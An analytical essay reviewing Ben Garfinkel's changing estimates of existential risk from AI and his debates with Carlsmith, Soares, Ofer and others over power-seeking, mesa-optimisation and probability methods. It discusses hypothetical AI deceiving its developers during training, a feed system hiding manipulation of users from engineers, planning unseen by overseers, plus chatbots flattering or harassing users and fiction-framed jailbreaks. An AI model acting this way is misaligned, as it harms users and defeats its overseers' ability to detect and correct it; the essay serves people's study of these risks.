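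Carlsmith found the comparison with virus research fairly compelling, but he pointed to the reaction to the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He also expected developers to spend years working with moderately dangerous systems, trying them in limited settings and withdrawing them when something went wrong, which is close to what Garfinkel expects. The nuclear accidents suggest that a frightening failure can slow a whole industry, but the pandemic suggests that even a very harmful one may not be enough. Garfinkel's argument depends on faults showing up early and on people acting on them, and his replies in the thread were mostly about whether faults would show up early.

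### A news feed that maximises engagement

Garfinkel had said it was hard to see how some of the classic arguments apply to present-day machine learning. Ofer thought they applied straightforwardly, because developers using deep reinforcement learning train a neural network to earn as much reward as possible over time, which is the kind of agent *Superintelligence* describes. His example was the program that chooses what each Facebook user sees. He guessed that the company trains it by reinforcement learning and rewards it for keeping users engaged. With enough data and computing power, he argued, such a program would have the usual reasons to gain power. It might learn to make users depressed because depressed users stay longer, and to avoid doing so whenever engineers might notice.

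Garfinkel agreed that instrumental convergence applies to such systems. He found the focus on self-improvement awkward, along with the stories in which a machine takes a spoken command too literally. He imagined a simple version of the feed that orders friends' recent posts and is rewarded for the length of each browsing session. Training it for longer might cause addiction or political polarisation, but he would be surprised if it threatened humanity's existence.

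His reasons were that sessions are short, so the program would have no long-run objectives, and that it can do little except order posts. To learn how to manipulate the outside world precisely, it would have to try a huge number of strange strategies, most of which would earn very little reward. If it started to learn this, he expected engineers to notice long before it could kill everyone to stop sessions from ending.

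Ofer answered that a company would not want such a short horizon. If the feed shows a user a horrible post by a troll, the user might argue with the troll for hours, then decide that Facebook is awful and stay away for months. A program that counts only the current session would learn that showing the post was a good decision. The company would be worse off, so it has a reason to reward the program for engagement over a much longer period.

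The usual formula makes the difference clear. The program maximises

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is today's reward, *r*₁ is tomorrow's, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Say the post gains four extra hours today and costs one hour a day for the next ninety days. If *γ* is 0.5, the later losses count as only about one hour, and training favours the post. If *γ* is 0.99, they count as about 59 hours, and training discourages it. Ofer argued that Facebook's own *γ* was probably close to 1, since an hour of a user's time today is not worth a hundred times as much as an hour next month. Many other companies also care about the long-term effects of their systems.

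Ofer was right about the horizon, and Garfinkel did not reply to the point in the thread. Garfinkel's other reasons hold up better. A long horizon gives a program more use for elaborate plans, but doesn't give it more actions or make those plans easier to discover. Ofer answered that neither obstacle would matter as computing power, data and network size grew without limit, but those conditions are far from those of any feed a company might run. The exchange weakens Garfinkel's general reassurance more than his verdict on this example, because a company could give another system both a long horizon and many ways of acting.

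News feeds also raise a problem with the house-cleaning robot that Garfinkel had used to argue that developers would notice bad goals and fix them. The robot's makers want it to spare the furniture because otherwise nobody will buy it. Another commenter pointed out that companies that run recommendation systems, automated advertising or stock trading can profit when their systems ignore other people's interests, so such a company might notice the fault and keep it.

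### Mesa-optimisation

An Alignment Newsletter contributor largely agreed with Garfinkel's criticisms of Bostrom and was glad that he and others were making them, but called mesa-optimisation the best current case for AI risk. Garfinkel had discussed mesa-optimisation only briefly in the interview. He wanted a fuller version of the argument, and suggested that systems may learn the wrong goals because they are not yet sophisticated enough to represent the right ones. If so, further training might correct those goals.

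The contributor was less willing to wait for a detailed argument, reasoning that AI is a new technology, and none has yet wiped out humanity, but that it could also be classed as a new intelligent species, and humans have driven less intelligent species to extinction. A reader objected that orangutans, octopuses and New Caledonian crows are intelligent and pose no such danger. The contributor replied that the right comparison was with species more intelligent than humans. Humans have never met one, so although the comparison may justify taking the danger seriously, it gives little basis for estimating a probability.

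The contributor's evidence for mesa-optimisation itself was the analogy with human evolution. Soares used the same comparison and gave contraception as the proof. Carlsmith replied that developers could look for differences in goals and design training to prevent them, which evolution did not do. So the example shows that selecting for one thing can produce an agent with a different goal, but it is weaker evidence of how often this will happen when people are trying to avoid it.

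Garfinkel's suggestion about further training is plausible when a system makes a mistake because it doesn't understand what people want, since a more capable system should understand better. But a system could understand perfectly and still want something else, and if it behaved well in training for that reason, the feedback would contain no error to correct. On this point the critics have the better argument in principle, though Shah, who edited the newsletter, had himself written that it was not yet clear whether training produces such systems.

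Shah agreed with Garfinkel overall, but thought some of his objections didn't address the classic arguments because they started from current machine learning. As Shah understood it, the classic claim was that any superintelligent system must pursue goals and seek power. If present methods don't produce systems like that, a defender could say that they won't produce superintelligence either. Shah did not find this defence particularly convincing, but could see its appeal. It protects the classic arguments from evidence about current systems, but also makes them very hard to test.

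### Multiplying probabilities

Soares's other main objection was to Carlsmith's method of splitting the argument into six steps and multiplying their probabilities. The objection applies to anyone who uses this method, but it was not a criticism of Garfinkel, whose low estimate does not come from a published calculation of this kind.

The multiplication is correct if each figure is the probability of a step given that all the earlier ones have happened. But Soares thinks people try to look reasonably uncertain about every step, and so choose figures too close to 50 per cent. Three steps at about 50 per cent each give an answer of about 12.5 per cent, and six give about 1.6 per cent. The number of steps then largely determines an answer that should depend on the evidence.

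The probabilities of later steps should often rise sharply once earlier ones have happened, because the steps may share a cause. For example, suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous, with each of six steps 90 per cent likely, or safe, with each 30 per cent likely. Before anything happens, each step has a probability of 60 per cent. Multiplying the six together gives 4.7 per cent, but the true chance of all six happening is about 27 per cent. Someone who had seen the first five happen would be almost sure that the world is dangerous, and should put the sixth at about 90 per cent.

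Soares put his own figures into Carlsmith's argument. A three-step version gave him 77 per cent and the six-step version about 69 per cent, and he took the gap as a sign that he had not fully escaped the bias. He also showed how the method could produce the opposite result. If survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously, and these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent.

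Carlsmith replied that some arguments do depend on many separate things. Someone who predicts that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, he said, should multiply the probabilities. He thought a shared cause should appear as a separate premise, and that the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when advanced AI arrives. He also pointed out that humanity might survive without all three conditions in Soares's example.

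Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, thought that asking how a catastrophe might happen leads people to picture one dangerous system, when safety requires reaching a state in which nobody releases one. If twenty developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64 per cent. Lifland's own estimates for the six steps came to about 30 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's original 5 per cent. Carlsmith agreed that the report could have stressed the need for such a state more, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other questions.

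Soares and Lifland also chose their figures by judgement, so these objections don't prove that the higher estimates are right. But the point about shared causes is relevant to Garfinkel's reasoning about accidents, even though he attached no numbers to it. He thought an accident would require both a bad method and missed warnings, and a training method that produced systems good at deceiving their developers would make both more likely.

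## How his estimates changed, and what later AI systems show about his reasoning

Garfinkel has publicly given a numerical estimate of the risk from AI at least three times, each time in answer to a different question. In July 2020 he gave a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century. A commenter who kept a database of such estimates replied that only one other was lower, though few people had published any.

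Another commenter recalled Garfinkel telling Lempel and colleagues that his estimate had dropped by an order of magnitude, and inferred that it must have started at 1 to 10 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the commenter proposed about 10 per cent for people who accept the classic arguments and about 1 per cent for people who reject them but still expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel found these numbers reasonable and said they were roughly his own. He added that someone fully convinced by the classic arguments might be justified in giving a much higher figure.

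His next estimate is in his review of Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides the argument into six steps. In the form he filled in, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked for the probability of each step by 2070, assuming the earlier steps hold. The review is undated, but he wrote it between the 2020 thread and a 2023 interview.

| Step | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
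|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power become possible and affordable | 65% | 30% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 15% |
| Some systems seek power and do about a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 50% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% |
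| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
| All six | about 5% | about 0.4% |

Garfinkel's figures multiply out as 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.00405, roughly a thirteenth of Carlsmith's result. His doubts about timing lower his answer by a factor of about 2.2 relative to Carlsmith's, his doubts about the difficulty of alignment by a factor of 2.7, and his lower figures for the last three steps by another factor of 2.2. Because he multiplied steps to reach this estimate, Soares's warning that the method tends to produce low answers applies to it. Garfinkel also found it hard to judge the trillion dollars of damage separately from the permanent loss of power, and would rather have estimated the loss of power directly.

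By May 2023 his estimate had risen. In *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he said that for the past six months or so he had been giving "low to mid single digits" for this century. He knew this was below the average in his field, where 20 per cent was not unusual. The interview appears to contain his latest public estimate. As executive director of GovAI, he wrote in its 2025 annual report that its work "has never been more important", but this is not an estimate of the risk.

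### Whether he became more worried

The 0.4 per cent figure is consistent with the 2020 range, because it covers a shorter period and only one route to catastrophe. The 2023 figure is harder to reconcile with that range. The 2020 question covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI and ran about twenty years further into the future, while in 2023 he was talking mainly about unsafe systems getting out of control. Both differences should have made the 2023 figure smaller. He said his method was too rough for the exact period to matter much, but if he meant something like 2 to 5 per cent, his estimate had at least doubled.

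He did not explain the rise. In the interview, he never mentioned the 2020 figure or attributed the rise to language models. He mentioned Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had harassed users for believing that the second *Avatar* film was already out, but only as an example of evidence that nobody knows how to weigh. Expecting advanced AI sooner could not account for all of the rise either. If he had been certain that the systems in Carlsmith's first step would exist by 2070, and had changed nothing else, his estimate would have been 1.35 per cent.

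In his review of Carlsmith's report, Garfinkel wrote that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his views most. In 2020 he had taken comfort in the thought that no sane person would release a machine they knew to be deadly. He may have come to rely on that thought less, but he did not say how much the discussion changed his estimate.

### Why he expected training to work

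Garfinkel said his most important disagreement with Carlsmith was over how difficult alignment is. He accepted that most possible goals would favour seizing power, but not that a system whose goals are slightly wrong will usually seize it. In his example, trainers use human feedback to penalise a robot for anything close to violence and for using the one door in the building marked "FIRE EXIT". In a new building, the robot remains peaceful but walks through a different fire exit, so its training has partly failed without making it seek power.

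Carlsmith, replying in the Open Philanthropy form, called this a useful kind of example. He agreed that developers might manage to remove power-seeking even from systems with other faults, and said this possibility was one of his main sources of optimism. He was unsure whether the systems' aversion to seeking power would last as they became more capable.

Garfinkel also distrusted talk of an AI system's "objectives", because it makes harmless behaviour sound like a delicate balance. He compared that balance to strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and trying to keep it still. A human couch potato makes plans and understands how the world works, yet nobody thinks a small change in his goals would start him on a campaign of conquest. Carlsmith answered that even an ordinary couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and that the hard part is building one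 who is also better than any human at science, strategy and persuasion.

Garfinkel also thought that for human feedback to turn a helpful assistant into a system able to conquer the world, trainers would have to reward worse and worse behaviour for a long time, including clumsy attempts at conquest. He asked whether killing everyone is a natural way for useful AI to fail, as crashing is for planes, or an unnatural one, as exploding is for trousers, and regarded the question as open. But Carlsmith's main fear was that people would reward good behaviour from a system that was behaving well only to gain power later, not that they would reward visibly bad behaviour. The distance between a helpful assistant and a system able to conquer the world gives little protection against such deception.

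Garfinkel conceded part of this when he discussed planning. An agent that had to learn world domination by trial and error would not get far before somebody stopped it. But a system that can rehearse inside a simulation its overseers cannot read might make its early mistakes unseen. He thought planning could raise the risk substantially, but he was confused about how much and wanted more analysis than the report offered.

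He based his 75 per cent for the last step on different reasons. He could imagine a system that refuses to give up control but otherwise governs by roughly human values, like a benign dictator. He also thought that people who kept control might treat AI systems terribly, in which case losing control by accident could be better.

### Human evolution as evidence for both sides

In the 2023 interview Garfinkel returned to human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training adjusts the system towards the ones they prefer. If the raters consistently penalise violence and deception, the system might come to dislike violence in general, or it might avoid violence only while somebody can stop it. He thought people who worry about AI dismissed the more hopeful outcome too quickly, though he would not recommend relying on it.

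The usual argument for the less hopeful outcome is the comparison with human evolution. In his review, Garfinkel first answered that it would have been more alarming if humans had evolved a single-minded drive to spread their genes, because that would have suggested that trainers have little freedom to shape a system's goals. Carlsmith did not see why that would follow. He takes the example to show that selecting for a result need not produce an agent that pursues it, and he seems to be right about this.

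Garfinkel's second answer is better. Violence often helped people pass on their genes in prehistory, and he recalled high-end estimates that those who did so had committed an average of about one murder for every four people. Yet most people now have a strong aversion to killing that does not come from calculating the consequences. The aversion even extends to cases that evolution never selected against. Drone operators suffer from post-traumatic stress, and few people would kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for ten dollars, even if nobody would find out. Developers can penalise violence in AI systems far more consistently than evolution selected against it in humans, so he would expect the aversion to be at least as strong in those systems.

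But he also acknowledged that some people have no such aversion, and that a few have set themselves on fire in political protest, which natural selection must have worked strongly against. Some effective altruists care about the welfare of digital minds in distant galaxies billions of years from now, which nobody could have predicted from the conditions in which humans evolved. AI training, he suggested, might likewise produce odd goals in some systems and weak inhibitions in others. He concluded that the example of evolution is more reassuring than very frightened people think, but less so than very calm people think.

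Garfinkel's drone example also supports both sides. He observed that people are less averse to killing with a drone than with their hands, presumably because killing with a drone is less like anything their ancestors did. A very capable AI system would also have ways of doing harm that never came up in its training.

### Expecting to be reassured, and worrying anyway

Garfinkel told Hear This Idea that closer study would probably show that the arguments for catastrophe are weaker than they look. He thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance that they would turn out to be very strong, like a valid proof with some gaps still to fill.

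To explain how someone can expect reassurance and still worry, he described a person who hears that bees are dying out. The person sees no danger at first, becomes alarmed after learning that bees pollinate crops and that their numbers are falling fast, and calms down after learning that most food does not depend on bees. Anyone who stops halfway will overestimate the risk because they happened to learn the alarming facts first. He thought that people who study existential risk had gone through something similar with climate change and nuclear war. Two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and researchers chose to study both more closely because they already seemed frightening.

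A calculation shows how the pieces fit together. The 10 per cent is his, but the other figures are only illustrative. Suppose the risk is 0.5 per cent if the arguments are weak and 40 per cent if they are strong:

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 40% ≈ 4.5%

Someone with these beliefs should estimate 4.5 per cent today, even though they expect further study to lower that estimate nine times out of ten. Almost nine tenths of it comes from the possibility to which they give only a 10 per cent chance. If they cut that chance to 5 per cent, the total falls to about 2.5 per cent. Garfinkel said that nobody should hold an estimate of this risk firmly, since people cannot agree on where to start or how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The calculation also accounts for the shared causes that Soares thought multiplication tends to miss, because strong arguments would make several of Carlsmith's steps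 likely at once.

### Why he ranks unsafe AI first

Garfinkel thought some other lasting harms from AI were more likely. He saw a more than 10 per cent chance that democracy would suffer once machines could do police work and most people's labour had lost its value. He also thought people might well mishandle the ethics of designing AI systems that could be conscious. He still advised anyone who cares about the long term to put catastrophic accidents first, although in London in 2018 he had said that instability worried him more.

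His reason was that people can reduce the risk of accidents. Nearly everyone wants AI systems to do what their makers intend, so developers would adopt a reliable way of making them safe, or of detecting unsafe ones, if it arrived in time. By then the world might also have trustworthy AI systems to help defend against the rare dangerous one. If the methods arrive too late, the damage could be permanent. More safety researchers, better auditing and slower releases could therefore determine which outcome happens. He could not explain how people might similarly preserve democracy, because competition might undo whatever they agreed.

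Garfinkel could not imagine an American company releasing a product that it believed had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but he could easily imagine one ignoring a 0.25 per cent chance. He thought states might accept more risk, especially in wartime. He mentioned stories that some Manhattan Project scientists saw a small chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and the test went ahead.

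### Whether warnings come first

Later AI systems offer some evidence on three of his expectations. One was that smaller failures would come before a catastrophe and that people would act on them. The Bing chatbot's hostility to users became public in February 2023, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations that month. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily.

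Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning that month. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes new controls, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training and a system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

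Neither case tests the part of his argument that his critics doubted most. Users could see these faults, but Garfinkel had conceded that developers might miss problems in an AI system's planning if they could not read it.

### Whether good conduct spreads

Later systems have partly met his hope that penalties would create a general aversion to harm. Developers have used human feedback to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and the chatbots also refuse many requests that never came up in training. But users have repeatedly found jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse, sometimes just by presenting the request as fiction.

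Jailbreaks count against the simplest version of his argument, in which trainers correct bad acts and the system develops a reliable aversion to them. The refusals support the weaker claim that training can produce good conduct beyond the cases it covers. Neither settles his main question, which is whether a system would do harm on its own initiative once nobody could stop it, because a jailbreak involves a person who is trying to make the system misbehave.

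### Whether AI can improve itself

Garfinkel had called self-improvement an awkward fit for machine learning. In 2023 he added that few people would care much if somebody leaked the code used to train a leading AI system. Ofer had already objected in the Garfinkel thread that researchers were using reinforcement learning to design neural networks, so AI could speed up its own development without rewriting itself.

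Ofer's version now looks closer to what is happening. AI companies use their own models to write much of their code, including code used to build later models. This is not the sudden rewriting that Garfinkel found implausible, but his objection is little help in predicting how fast progress will be once AI systems do much of the research.

Forecasters disagree about how quickly AI will transform society. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and producing superintelligence within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would transform society over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new technology.

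If events follow anything like the scenario, Garfinkel's estimate of a 30 per cent chance of powerful planning systems by 2070 was far too low, and there will be less time for the trial and error he was counting on. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, he could still be right to expect gradual change, even though AI has begun to help build its successors.
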